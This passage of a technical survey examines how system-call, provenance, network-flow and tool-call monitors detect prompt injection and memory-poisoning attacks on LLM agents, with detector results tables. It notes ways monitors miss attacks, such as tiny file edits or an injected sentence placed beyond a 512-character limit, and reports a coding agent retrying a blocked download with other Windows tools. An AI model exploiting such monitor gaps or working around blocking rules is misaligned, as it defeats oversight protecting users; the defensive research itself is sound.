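Forrest and colleagues expected the profile to be stable because most programs have static code with system calls at fixed places. An agent's own code is static too, but the model's output determines which other programs the agent starts, and the agent may write some of those programs itself. For example, a coding agent might run a compiler and later a Python script it wrote. A profile of the Python interpreter would then have to cover any possible Python program.

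In 1996, Forrest and colleagues compared normal runs of ten other commands against sendmail's profile, again using windows of six. Every harmless command deviated more than any of the sendmail attacks, with mismatches ranging from 4.8% for a web server to 32.1% for a detailed file listing. A detector with one profile for an agent and everything it starts could easily give a new harmless program a higher anomaly score than a break-in.

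Hofmeyr and colleagues kept a separate baseline for each program and planned to switch between them when one program started another. That would suit the invoice assistant, whose four tools have fixed code. It would also help a coding agent when it runs familiar programs, but a script the agent has just written has no baseline.

In a later review, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008), Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji explained that they had chosen server programs because these repeat a limited set of tasks. Earlier detectors had profiled human users, and critics complained that they raised many false alarms because users behave erratically. An agent that takes all kinds of requests has more in common with those users than with a server program.

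The method also detects only attacks that change the sequence of calls. The 1996 paper predicted that it would miss an intruder who used someone else's account. Prompt injection is similar because the attacker gets the agent to use its ordinary tools with its own permissions. Attackers of conventional programs have to work harder to look normal. One published attack on a file server needed 128 harmless calls to hide eight malicious ones, whereas an injected request to send an e-mail needs no extra calls to hide it.

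### Provenance graphs

A window of six calls covers a very short stretch of activity. A provenance graph keeps a longer history by recording how information flows between processes, files and network connections. Suppose the invoice assistant copies a sentence from an e-mail into a notes file, and a week later another process reads that file and contacts an outside address. The graph connects the copying to the later contact.

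Han, Pasquier and colleagues (2020), in *UNICORN*, built an anomaly detector on such graphs. It works in four steps:

1. It receives the graph as a stream of new connections.
2. It labels each item by its surroundings, several steps back in the graph, and counts how often each kind of surrounding occurs. Old events with no causal link to recent ones gradually lose weight.
3. It compresses the counts into a summary of fixed size, so that similar graphs have similar summaries.
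4. It groups the summaries from normal operation into clusters, which represent stages such as starting up and serving requests. A later summary that fits no cluster raises an alarm.

UNICORN doesn't update its model after training, so an attacker can't slowly shift the baseline, but legitimate changes in behavior will also cause alarms until someone retrains it. Han and colleagues also assume that the detector has thoroughly observed normal operation without any attacks. That is reasonable for a server that does the same work every week, but much harder to achieve for an agent whose tasks keep changing.

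### When the target is the agent's own memory

Many agents keep files that affect their later behaviour. Suppose the invoice assistant had a memory file, and an e-mail containing injected instructions made it add the note "Copy the auditor on changes to bank details". The assistant would read the note in later runs, long after the e-mail had gone. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-state attack, meaning one that alters the agent's own memory, instructions or configuration using permissions the agent legitimately has.

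The study tested a simplified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on four kinds of work: coding, research questions, operations and general assistance. The detectors were trained on 176 clean runs. Another 60 clean runs, three from each of 20 new scenarios, were used to measure false positives. In 32 of these 60 runs, the agent changed its own files as part of its normal work.

In 35 of the 55 attack runs, a poisoned message, file or tool response led the model to make a lasting harmful change. In the other 20, the researchers carried out operations such as deletions and permission changes directly from the agent's account, to test what would happen once an attacker controlled the agent.

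Four of the detectors use established methods. AIDE compares snapshots of files from before and after a run, and Falco applies rules to system events as they happen. Chen and colleagues limited both to the agent's own files, which isn't the default setting for either product. STIDE and UNICORN learned from the clean runs.

Five more detectors analyze only writes to the agent's files, mainly their size and timing. Two are statistical baselines, one pooled across all four kinds of work and one computed separately for each. The other three are small classifiers that also train on labelled attacks. All five apply only to the 23 attacks that include a write of measurable size.

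The last two columns are differences calculated from the paper's counts and don't appear in the paper. The difference would be about 0 for a detector that flags runs at random and 1 for a perfect one. If a detector couldn't judge a run, the final column counts that run as not flagged.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Clean runs flagged | True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | Same, over all 55 attacks and 60 clean runs |
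|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 52/55 | 32/60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Falco | 43/55 | 21/60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| STIDE | 55/55 | 58/60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| UNICORN | 35/41 | 35/47 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Pooled baseline | 19/23 | 10/60 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Per-workload baseline | 20/23 | 7/60 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression | 15/23 | 7/60 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 15/23 | 3/60 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Sum of small trees (FIGS) | 13/23 | 3/60 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

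STIDE caught every attack, but it also flagged nearly every clean run. The per-workload baseline has the best difference, 0.75, on the attacks it can assess. An operator who used it alone would miss the other 32 attacks, and counting those lowers the difference to 0.25, which is the fairer figure for a complete defence. The baseline could still be useful alongside a detector for deletions and permission changes.

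AIDE and Falco's apparent lead across all the attacks is misleading. AIDE detects changes very well, but it flagged all 32 clean runs in which the agent changed its own files, compared with 95% of attacks. It flagged none of the 28 clean runs without a change, and those runs account for the entire 0.41 difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates. Falco flagged 21 of the 32 clean runs with a change, or 66%, compared with 78% of attacks.

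STIDE did poorly partly because a single unfamiliar sequence of six calls anywhere in the agent's core programs was enough to raise an alarm, and agent runs contain many sequences. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 3,500 system events per session in a separate collection of agent sessions. If a clean run contained 3,500 sequences, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being unfamiliar, 97% of such runs would raise an alarm.

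Hofmeyr and colleagues used a more lenient rule, which flagged a sequence only if it differed from every known sequence in a minimum number of positions. Chen and colleagues report only the strict rule, so their result doesn't show how well STIDE could rank runs at other thresholds. But STIDE also flagged 26 of the 28 clean runs with no change to the agent's files, which suggests that it was mostly detecting ordinary variation.

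#### The graph named the writer

Chen and colleagues also compared 21 of the attacks with 21 matched clean runs, which had the same task, starting files and model settings but no malicious content. In all 42 runs, the provenance records showed which file had changed and that the agent had written to it.

If the injection arrived in a file, they could also follow the path from a file the agent read to the file it changed. That path was present in 12 of 13 attack runs and all 13 matched clean runs. In the other eight pairs, the content came through a user message or the network, so there was no file to trace.

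The graph is useful for an investigation because it shows which process changed the memory file and often what that process had read beforehand. But a clean run also reads a document and then writes a note. The graph records that information moved from one file to the other, not whether the document contained an instruction meant to deceive the agent. A detector that uses only what the clean and compromised runs have in common must give them the same score. A detector that also had the note's text, or information about whether the current task called for an update, would have more evidence for distinguishing them.

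#### Separate baselines helped a little

An agent's habits vary with the kind of work. Coding sessions changed an average of 0.15 of the agent's own files, while operations sessions changed 2.09. Even so, using a separate baseline for each kind of work removed only three false alarms and caught one more attack.

For each write, the two statistical baselines calculate

$$\max\left(\frac{|s-\mu_s|}{\sigma_s},\; \frac{|q-\mu_q|}{\sigma_q}\right),$$

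where $s$ is the change in the file's size, $q$ is the logarithm of the time since the last similar write, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the averages and standard deviations from clean runs. A score of 2 or more raises an alarm.

Suppose the invoice assistant's legitimate notes add 80 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the timing is ordinary. A malicious note of 95 bytes scores 0.75 and passes, while a legitimate note of 150 bytes scores 3.5 and raises an alarm. Knowing that the assistant does accounts work might change the average or the standard deviation, but it doesn't reveal what either note contains. The smallest attacks in Chen and colleagues' catalogue change four bytes or fewer, which is enough to alter a digit in a setting.

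Splitting the data also leaves less training data for each baseline. At 0.15 changed files per session, the 45 coding runs used for training would contain only about seven changes, and the method divides these again by file and type of operation. Any combination that never occurred in training counts as an anomaly, so a rare but legitimate update can cause an alarm even if its size is normal.

The improvement could also be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 5% to 32% for the pooled baseline and 0% to 27% for the per-workload one. Five clean test scenarios for each kind of work are too few to determine how much separate baselines help.

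#### Blocking and restoring changes

The operating system can also block changes to the agent's files. Chen and colleagues found that making a memory file read-only stopped direct writes, but the agent's account could still delete or replace the file. Three stricter controls blocked all six kinds of change tested, but they also blocked an approved update, so an agent that needs to learn from its work couldn't run normally under any of them.

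In one test, backups that the agent's account couldn't reach restored the files after all eight attacks. If the agent could write to the backup folder, an attacker could destroy the copies first. Someone still has to choose which copy to restore, because a recent one may contain the malicious note and an older one will lack legitimate updates.

Chen and colleagues suggest approving updates separately, for example by having a trusted program make every change to the memory file. For the invoice assistant, this program could accept routine notes about suppliers but require an employee's approval for any note that names a new recipient. The program would check the content of each update, which none of the tested detectors did.

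### Attacks that leave extra system calls

King and colleagues report better results from system calls. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, covering 17 types of attack, and trained detectors on labelled examples. For each test, they left one family of attacks out of the training data. Two standard classifiers using only counts and similar features from system calls reached AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.750 on the unfamiliar attacks. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter language model reached 0.922 when given a text summary of the same records.

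King and colleagues' results aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues', because the attacks differ and six of Chen and colleagues' nine detectors had no labelled attacks to learn from. In one of King and colleagues' attacks, a tampered tool server secretly copies passwords or other credentials into a log. The copying takes extra file operations that the agent's transcript doesn't show. Detectors trained on data that included this type of attack averaged an AUROC of 0.976 when given system calls and 0.586 when given the transcript and tool descriptions.

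For misleading text in retrieved documents, the transcript and tool descriptions scored 0.906, compared with 0.703 for system calls. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best average for 11 of the 12 groups of attacks. Host records are most useful when an attack makes the computer do something extra, and much less useful when it changes only the words in an operation the agent would have carried out anyway.

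The experiment may have favoured detectors that used system calls. A session counted as an attack only if the recordings showed the attack's effect, and for some attacks that effect was itself a pattern of system calls.

Some detectors also relied on details of the agent program. One reached an AUROC of only 0.662 on a different agent, mainly because it relied on the number of temporary files. Claude Code always creates some, but the other agent created none in 57% of sessions. An operator who changes the agent program should therefore retest the detector, even if the tasks stay the same.

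### Rules written for intruders

Most companies start with a security vendor's prewritten rules. King and colleagues found that Falco's default rules had an AUROC of 0.572 on their held-out attack families, close to guessing. These rules were written for servers, where a command shell or an unexpected download is unusual, but coding agents routinely start shells and download software.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyzes seven days of records from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. The security company counted the machines on which an AI agent's activity had triggered a blocking rule. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of the total and execution of suspicious commands for 28.8%. Because Sophos counted machines, an agent's repeated attempts at the same action didn't skew these percentages.

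In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org, the language's official site. It used `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Intruders often use `certutil` because it is already on the machine and looks trustworthy, so a Sophos rule blocked the download. One second later, the agent tried again with a different destination for the file. About ten minutes later, it tried several more variations, then switched to `bitsadmin`, another built-in Windows tool, which a second rule blocked.

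The file was legitimate, but the sequence looked like that of a human intruder. A simple malicious script usually stops when a command fails, whereas a person tries another way. Sophos notes that harmless agents now routinely do the same, so repeated attempts with different tools have become weaker evidence of an intruder.

The percentages are shares of alerts, so they don't measure how often the rules flag harmless agents. Calculating that rate also requires the number of harmless agent runs that set off no rule, which Sophos doesn't give. The 56.2% would be the same whether one agent in ten or one in ten thousand set off a rule. Sophos also didn't establish that every alert was harmless. It calls the data a "first-pass" look and says the shift in alerts isn't large yet. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a 685% rise in AI-related alerts between February and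 June 2026, but this figure also counts only alerts.

Sophos argues that some detection rules should keep firing because the activity is risky whoever starts it. The argument is convincing for access to credentials. In one case, a browser tool used by Claude Code decrypted sensitive browser data, almost certainly to automate an ordinary session. But an injected instruction could make the agent use the same access to steal an employee's logins, so blocking the decryption protects the employee even if the current run is harmless.

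The argument is weaker for the Python download, where the source was trustworthy and only the method was suspicious. If the company offers an approved way to install Python, it can keep the strict rule with little disruption. If it doesn't, the rule stops legitimate work and the agent keeps looking for another way to install Python, possibly one that no rule covers. Other rules need updating. Sophos had already adjusted one that was more than five years old, because agents were writing commands in a style that used to suggest deliberate disguise.

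Keeping a rule also changes what its alarms mean. When only intruders decrypted browser data, an alarm was strong evidence of a break-in, but now it may just mean that an agent did something the company doesn't allow. Writing about unapproved agents on company computers, Canale and Soulis similarly think the relevant question is whether the tool is authorised. An analyst who gets an alarm from the credential rule therefore needs to know which agent was running, whether the company had approved it, and what the employee had asked it to do.

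## Network intrusion detection applied to language-model traffic

Network intrusion detection looks for attacks in the traffic between machines. It needs no software on the machines it covers, so it also works for a laptop whose owner installed an agent without asking. Network records can sometimes show which agent was running, because an agent that uses a provider's hosted model has to contact that provider. However, most detectors keep only a summary of each connection and often discard the evidence of an attack on an agent.

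### From packets to flow records

Computers send data in packets, each with a header, which includes addresses and a size, and usually a payload, the data itself. A busy network carries too many packets to store for long, so detectors commonly group them into flows. A flow is the set of packets that share a source address, a destination address, two port numbers (which identify the programs at each end) and a transport protocol. For each flow, a recorder discards the payloads and keeps the endpoints, the bytes sent each way, the start time, the duration and sometimes statistics such as the average time between packets.

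Suppose run A of the invoice assistant produces these flows:

| Destination | Sent | Received | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 96 kB | 80 kB | 21 s |
| Mail server, to read | 2 kB | 24 kB | 0.6 s |
| Supplier database | 1 kB | 3 kB | 0.1 s |
| Mail server, to send | 5 kB | 1 kB | 0.4 s |

Run C, the theft, would produce nearly the same table, since the "auditor's" address is about as long as a colleague's.

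A flow-based anomaly detector learns which combinations of flow measurements are usual and scores new flows by how far they are from those combinations. If the assistant normally sends the provider 90 kB per run, with a standard deviation of 30 kB, a run that sends 900 kB is 27 standard deviations above the average. The cause could be theft of company files or a long contract attached to an e-mail. With many model services, the assistant resends the whole conversation at every step, so a 200 kB attachment that it reads at the start of a run with four tool calls adds 800 kB of traffic.

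Flow records work much better for detecting attacks that change the pattern of traffic. An intruder who scans a network for open services creates hundreds of short connections to different ports, and a flood of packets meant to overload a server raises the packet count. A detector can spot both attacks without reading any payloads.

### Why operators rarely adopted anomaly detection

By 2010, researchers had studied network anomaly detection for many years, but operators made little use of it. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had worked so well for product recommendation and spam filtering but so poorly for network intrusion detection.

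Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and treats everything else as suspicious, which is safe only if the normal examples are close to complete. They also point out that traffic volumes, connection lengths and the mix of applications can vary widely over short periods, even on a healthy network. Adding up traffic over hours or days smooths out much of this variation.

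An embedded model can make both problems worse because even a single program's traffic can then vary widely. A coding agent might contact a package registry and a documentation site in one run and three unfamiliar sites in the next. Aggregation helps less here, because a single theft does not stand out in a daily total. The invoice assistant is an easier case because its tools reach the same few machines whatever the model writes, so a new destination would still be informative.

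Errors also do far more harm than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be disastrous. Agents make both kinds of error worse. An agent can send out bank details seconds after reading an e-mail that contains injected instructions, before an analyst can look. If the operator blocks suspicious runs automatically instead, each false alarm interrupts somebody's work.

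Sommer and Paxson call the distance between an anomaly and an attack the "semantic gap". The detector finds that a flow is unusual, but the operator needs to know what it means, which depends partly on local policy. An embedded model widens the gap for a network monitor, because a large upload to a model provider has the same flow record whether an employee asked for a summary of a contract or an intruder is stealing it. The gap may be narrower than it ever was on networks for a monitor that has a tool-call log and the user's request, because the request states in plain language what the user wanted, and packets never included such a statement.

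Intrusion detectors are still difficult to evaluate. Real traffic contains private data, so companies rarely release it, and researchers have often relied on simulated or outdated datasets. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) describes scarce data as a long-recognised obstacle. Many new datasets have appeared recently, but they haven't solved the problem. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a position paper on intrusion detection with public datasets, argues that the research is almost entirely incomparable and irreproducible.

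Agent researchers have the advantage that they can simulate the tools, generate thousands of runs and publish them without exposing anyone's mail. But simulation introduces its own faults. In Abbasi and colleagues' study of agent benchmarks, for example, the date distinguished benign runs from attacks.

#### The field in 2026

Sixteen years later, research and practice are still far apart. In *SoK: Reshaping Research on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese (2026) finds that operational systems hardly reflect the results of hundreds of papers, and attributes this to a misunderstanding of what such systems are. Some evaluations include no experiment in a network, even a synthetic one. Researchers also tend to score detectors on individual samples, while operators triage high-level reports.

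An agent run with twenty tool calls might produce twenty alarms about one injected e-mail, but an analyst would want one report with the request, the e-mail and the actions that followed. Apruzzese points out that nobody can expect a compromised detector to work well. A monitor that runs under the agent's own account is therefore a poor choice, because an injected instruction could alter it.

Most operators still depend on misuse detection, which matches traffic against rules called signatures. Feng and Sakurai (2025), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, count signature matching among the most widely deployed methods, while neural-network detectors remain hard to deploy after more than two decades of work. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, report that many security operations centres rely heavily on signature tools such as Suricata. A signature for a phrase like "ignore previous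 rules" could in theory catch some prompt injections on the network, but only if the tool can read the payload.

### What the network no longer shows

A network intrusion detector usually can't read the content of language-model traffic, because agents normally reach their models and web-based tools over TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS hides the prompt, the reply and the arguments of every tool call. The detector can still observe the addresses, sizes and times. In most connections it can also observe the name of the server, which the client sends unencrypted at the start, though newer versions of the protocol can hide it.

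Without the name, the address may identify little. Many services sit behind a content delivery network, a company that answers requests for thousands of customers from a shared set of addresses. A connection to one of those addresses could be to a model, a tool server or a newspaper's website. Model gateways such as OpenRouter cause a similar problem, because requests to dozens of models go to the same destination.

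Calls from an agent to a model or tool on the same machine don't cross the network. A coding agent with a local model could read and rewrite files throughout a project without sending a packet, and a network monitor would have nothing to score until the agent contacted another machine.

A company can recover some of this evidence by routing traffic through a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts it, or by recording on the host. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that host monitors handle encrypted traffic well but use the machine's resources and may detect attacks late if they don't run continuously.

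### What streamed replies reveal

Encryption hides text but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe the relationship as

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. Most chat services stream their replies, which means they send each token as soon as the model has generated it. Suppose the first three tokens of a reply are "Send", " the" and " invoice", which have 4, 4 and 8 characters with the spaces. If each travels alone with 200 bytes of overhead, an observer records sizes of 204, 204 and 208 and can subtract the overhead. When several tokens share a packet, as *NetEcho* (2025) explains, the observer can recover only their total length.

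McDonald and Bar Or tested whether such sizes and timings reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, holding back a fifth of the phrasings for testing. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing on this data. The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the models and at least 71% on the rest.

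McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, the classifier could find up to a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. However, a single error in the test data can change this projection greatly. For several of those models, precision fell to 10.5% when the classifier had to find half the target conversations, which is what one false alarm among about 2,350 ordinary test questions would produce. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the results conservatively.

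Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to recover more than the topic. They recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models and also used recordings of teams of agents working on ten kinds of task. They gave the classifier only the size, time and direction of each packet.

A classifier identified which of ten language models produced the traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the accuracy for each model, averaged over the ten). The most useful features described bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in one direction. For a fixed model, response traffic alone was enough to identify a prompt's category, out of six, 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. An observer could identify the type of task a team of agents was working on about 86% of the time, and 66.5% to 78% of the time when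 recording only one agent's traffic.

One of the six prompt categories was adversarial requests. According to the published figures, the classifier labelled 71% of these correctly and mislabelled about 7% of the others as adversarial. That is surprisingly good for a monitor that has no access to the text, but the category contained only ten different prompts.

#### Could a defender use the leak?

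Both studies treat traffic analysis as a threat to privacy, but a company could apply the same methods to its own network. The most promising use is probably detecting when a provider has changed the model. Pouryousef and colleagues distinguished two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter network, one of which had further training on science. A passive monitor could look for such a change without sending probe prompts.

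Traffic fingerprints also change for harmless reasons. Adding instructions before and after the user's prompt cut model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%, so editing the system prompt might trigger a false alarm about a new model. Setting the temperature to 0.3 cut identification to 75.0%. Task identification fell from 83% to 52% when a classifier trained on teams with one pattern of coordination was tested on teams with another. Conditions were also favourable, since the researchers ran the models on their own server and recorded the traffic before internet delays could blur its timing.

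These classifiers have a more basic limitation, the "closed world" in Sommer and Paxson's title. They assign every conversation to one of the categories in their training data, so a classifier trained on ten models has to label an eleventh as one of those ten. The categories are also too broad to distinguish run C from run A, because both runs use the same model for the same kind of task on the same topic.

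The leak is also shrinking, and each improvement in users' privacy leaves a network monitor with less information. After McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to streamed replies. In a test on one model, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Sending dummy packets helped somewhat but increased traffic to two to three times its original volume.

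### Moving the method up to tool calls

If packets reveal too little, the same method can be applied where the content is readable. A monitor at a tool gateway can treat an agent's session, meaning one run, much as a network detector treats a flow:

| On a network | In an agent | In run C |
|---|---|---|
| Packet | Tool call and its response | `send_mail` |
| Flow | Session | All four calls |
| Header and timing | Tool name, sizes, order, timing | Much the same as run A |
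| Payload | Arguments and responses | The injected sentence and the outside address |

Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* is the most direct test of this analogy. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It provided 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks changed the arguments of a tool call, its response or, in 82% of cases, both. For example, an attacker might replace a file path or change a safety check's result from "true" to "false".

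Zavrak represented each session as a graph of tool calls with two kinds of link. One joins consecutive calls, and the other joins two calls when text from the first call's response reappears in the second call's arguments. The detectors learned from labelled examples of both kinds of session. One version used only metadata for each call: the tool's name, the length of the response, and a number computed from the arguments that reveals little more than whether two sets of arguments are identical. Another used embeddings of the arguments and the response.

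With metadata, the AUROC was 0.640. With content it rose to 0.917 for the same design, a neural network called GraphSAGE that passes information along the links of a graph. Three of the four simpler detectors did at least as well with content:

| Detector, using content | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Neural network without the graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
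| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

The last two combine many decision trees. Neither uses the links between calls, so nearly all the useful information was in the text.

The metadata result is less general than it looks, because the attacks in RAS-Eval change arguments and responses by design, which left little to detect in the metadata. An attack that made an agent open fifty extra files would be easier to detect from metadata alone. Zavrak's metadata also omitted timing, which network detectors depend on, and the score varied widely across three repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.106. Still, run C is the kind of attack that RAS-Eval represents, and for that kind the evidence clearly favours content over metadata.

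#### Keeping tasks apart

For all those figures, Zavrak used 70% of the tasks for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing, so no task appeared in more than one group. This test is stricter than splitting the sessions at random, as many studies do. When Zavrak split them at random, the AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 for metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 for a content detector.

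RAS-Eval has about 47 attacked sessions for each task, so a random split puts sessions closely related to nearly every test session in the training data. The detector can learn that a particular combination of tool and response length belongs to an attacked version of one calendar task, which doesn't help it with a task it has never encountered. The random split improved results more for metadata than for content, so someone who ran only that test would conclude that metadata works nearly as well as content.

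#### Attacks it missed

Detection rates differed widely between types of attack, which the overall scores do not show. In one repetition, the GraphSAGE detector caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses and 81.8% of those that changed only responses, but only 36.8% of those that changed only arguments. The last figure is based on 21 of 57 sessions, and even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 26% to 50%, is poor. Replacing one file path or address barely changes the embedding of the whole set of arguments.

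In run C, the evidence is the injected sentence in the response to `read_mail` and the outside address in the arguments of `send_mail`. But the detector embeds only the first 512 characters of each text. If an attacker put the injected sentence at the end of a long e-mail, the detector would have little evidence except the outside address.

Results were also much weaker on ATBench, a collection of 502 benign and 497 unsafe sessions with over 2,000 tools. GraphSAGE scored 0.762. The best detector, a random forest, scored 0.784, catching 61% of the attacks and flagging 21% of benign sessions. Zavrak attributes the weaker results to subtler attacks and short sessions, typically with two or three calls. Cho and colleagues had reached 0.894 on ATBench with features that included message lengths and error rates. The two tests weren't identical, but the gap in scores suggests that embeddings alone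 don't make the best use of a tool-call log.

The AUROC of 0.986 on Zavrak's combined dataset may overstate how well the detector identifies attacks. Zavrak added 832 benign sessions from a third source that contributed no attacks, so a detector could score well partly by recognising where a session came from.

### One model behind every attack

RAS-Eval has a similar weakness. Its benign sessions come from eight models, while all its attacks target a single model, glm-4-flash. A detector could therefore score well by recognising how glm-4-flash writes its arguments, rather than by detecting attacks.

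Zavrak checked for this by training a classifier to pick out the benign glm-4-flash sessions from their metadata. Its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, so metadata doesn't seem to identify the model. But the detectors' success didn't come from metadata, and the check didn't cover the embeddings, which Zavrak accepts might carry the model's style. Testing only on glm-4-flash would be the cleanest solution, but RAS-Eval has too few benign sessions from it (the average across eight models is about 76 per model).

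All the attacks came from the same model, so a detector that recognised only that model's style should have caught every type of attack about equally often. GraphSAGE caught 87% of one type and 37% of another, which means it was responding at least partly to the manipulation. No such breakdown is available for XGBoost or the random forest, so style could explain some of their lead. Comparing their false-positive rates on benign glm-4-flash sessions and benign sessions from other models would help show whether it does.

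### What carries over from networks

Grouping calls into session records works well for language-model traffic. Like a flow record, a session record gives an analyst one thing to investigate, and it keeps the request together with what followed. Timing is a weakness of both. A flow record is complete only when the connection ends. Zavrak's detector evaluates a session only after its last call, when the bank details have already been sent, so it can support an investigation but can't block the e-mail.

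Linking calls by the data that passes between them is promising, but there is little evidence for it. In run C, such a link would show the supplier's bank details passing from `query_suppliers` to `send_mail`, and an operator could forbid that whenever the recipient is outside the company. Zavrak's version is too crude for this because it links two calls whenever one of the first five words of a response has more than four letters and appears in later arguments. The word "Halden" would create a link in almost every benign run. In the tests, adding the graph to the same kind of network raised the AUROC by at most 0.021, and one graph design did slightly worse than no graph.

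Learning from normal behaviour alone worked poorly, as Sommer and Paxson would have predicted. Zavrak trained a network on benign sessions, then fine-tuned it with labels. With a tenth of the labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for the same network trained on labels from the start. With all the labels, the two performed about equally. A tenth of the labels still includes roughly 300 attacks, far more than the accounts department is likely to have. None of the detectors in the study worked without labelled attacks, so even the 0.975 isn't strictly a result for anomaly detection.

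Intrusion detection's careful evaluation practices transfer best to language-model traffic. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends keeping information from the test period out of calibration and repeating training from different random starting points. Similar precautions for agents are to keep baseline and test tasks separate and to take benign and attacked runs from the same models. The accounts department could test its detector on suppliers and requests that were not in the baseline, using the same version of the assistant for benign and injected runs.

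Network intrusion detection's reliance on metadata doesn't carry over to language-model traffic. Network monitors could often ignore the payload, which kept storage small and messages private. To catch run C, a monitor has to examine the e-mail, which some companies won't allow. A gateway could check each message as it passes and, instead of storing the text, record only a few facts, such as whether the recipient is outside the company and whether the message contains a supplier's account number.

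## Telling malicious applications from benign ones

A monitor that reads e-mail arguments can catch run C, in which an attacker manipulated a benign program. Other applications are malicious from the start. An operator who finds an unfamiliar program on a company computer may have no record of its past behaviour, and has to decide whether it acts more like malicious or benign software. The accuracy of that decision depends on how much the two groups differ in what the monitor records.

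### A ceiling for every detector

A detector decides only from what it observes, so it has to treat two programs alike if they produce the same observations. The observations from most malicious and benign programs overlap only partly, and the total variation distance between their distributions measures how much they differ.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a malicious application produces observation $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a benign one does. A detector raises an alarm for some set $A$ of observations. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the sum of $P(x)$ over that set and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the sum of $Q(x)$, so

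$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_{x \in A}\bigl(P(x)-Q(x)\bigr) \;\le \sum_{x:\,P(x)>Q(x)}\bigl(P(x)-Q(x)\bigr) = \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because adding an observation to $A$ raises the sum only if $P(x)$ is larger than $Q(x)$. The best possible detector therefore flags exactly those observations that a malicious application is more likely to produce than a benign one. The sum on the right is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same observation. A detector that decides partly at random averages over several alarm sets, so it can't exceed the limit either.

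Suppose someone builds a malicious copy of the invoice assistant, and the monitor records only who receives e-mail in each run:

| Recipient | Malicious copy | Genuine assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues only | 50% | 90% |
| A known outside address | 20% | 8% |
| A new outside address | 30% | 2% |

The distance is $0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40$. Flagging all outside mail reaches that limit, with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The distance also limits the AUROC, because the true-positive rate can never exceed the false-positive rate by more than 0.40. The area under the curve is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}^2$, which is 0.82 here. (The best score for this table reaches only 0.71.)

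A more informative record can raise the limit on how well a monitor distinguishes malicious applications from benign ones, but a better algorithm can't. If the monitor watches ten independent runs of each application and raises an alarm when at least two of them mail a new outside address, it flags the malicious copy 85% of the time and the genuine assistant 1.6% of the time. Watching more runs helps only if the programs behave differently. If the statistical distance between their records is zero for one run and the runs are independent, it is still zero after a thousand runs.

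### Rare behaviour and malicious behaviour

The best alarm set depends on both $P$ and $Q$, but an anomaly detector has only recordings of benign behaviour. Many detectors therefore flag any behaviour that has a low probability density under the baseline. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this method can fail even if the detector knows the benign distribution perfectly.

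Density is probability per unit of measurement, so it changes with the scale. Suppose 10% of an application's benign runs upload between 1 and 10 kB and 90% upload between 10 and 1,000 kB, with every size in a band equally likely:

| Upload | Density per kB | Density per unit of $\log_{10}$(kB) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kB | 0.0111 | 0.13 |
| 500 kB | 0.0009 | 1.05 |

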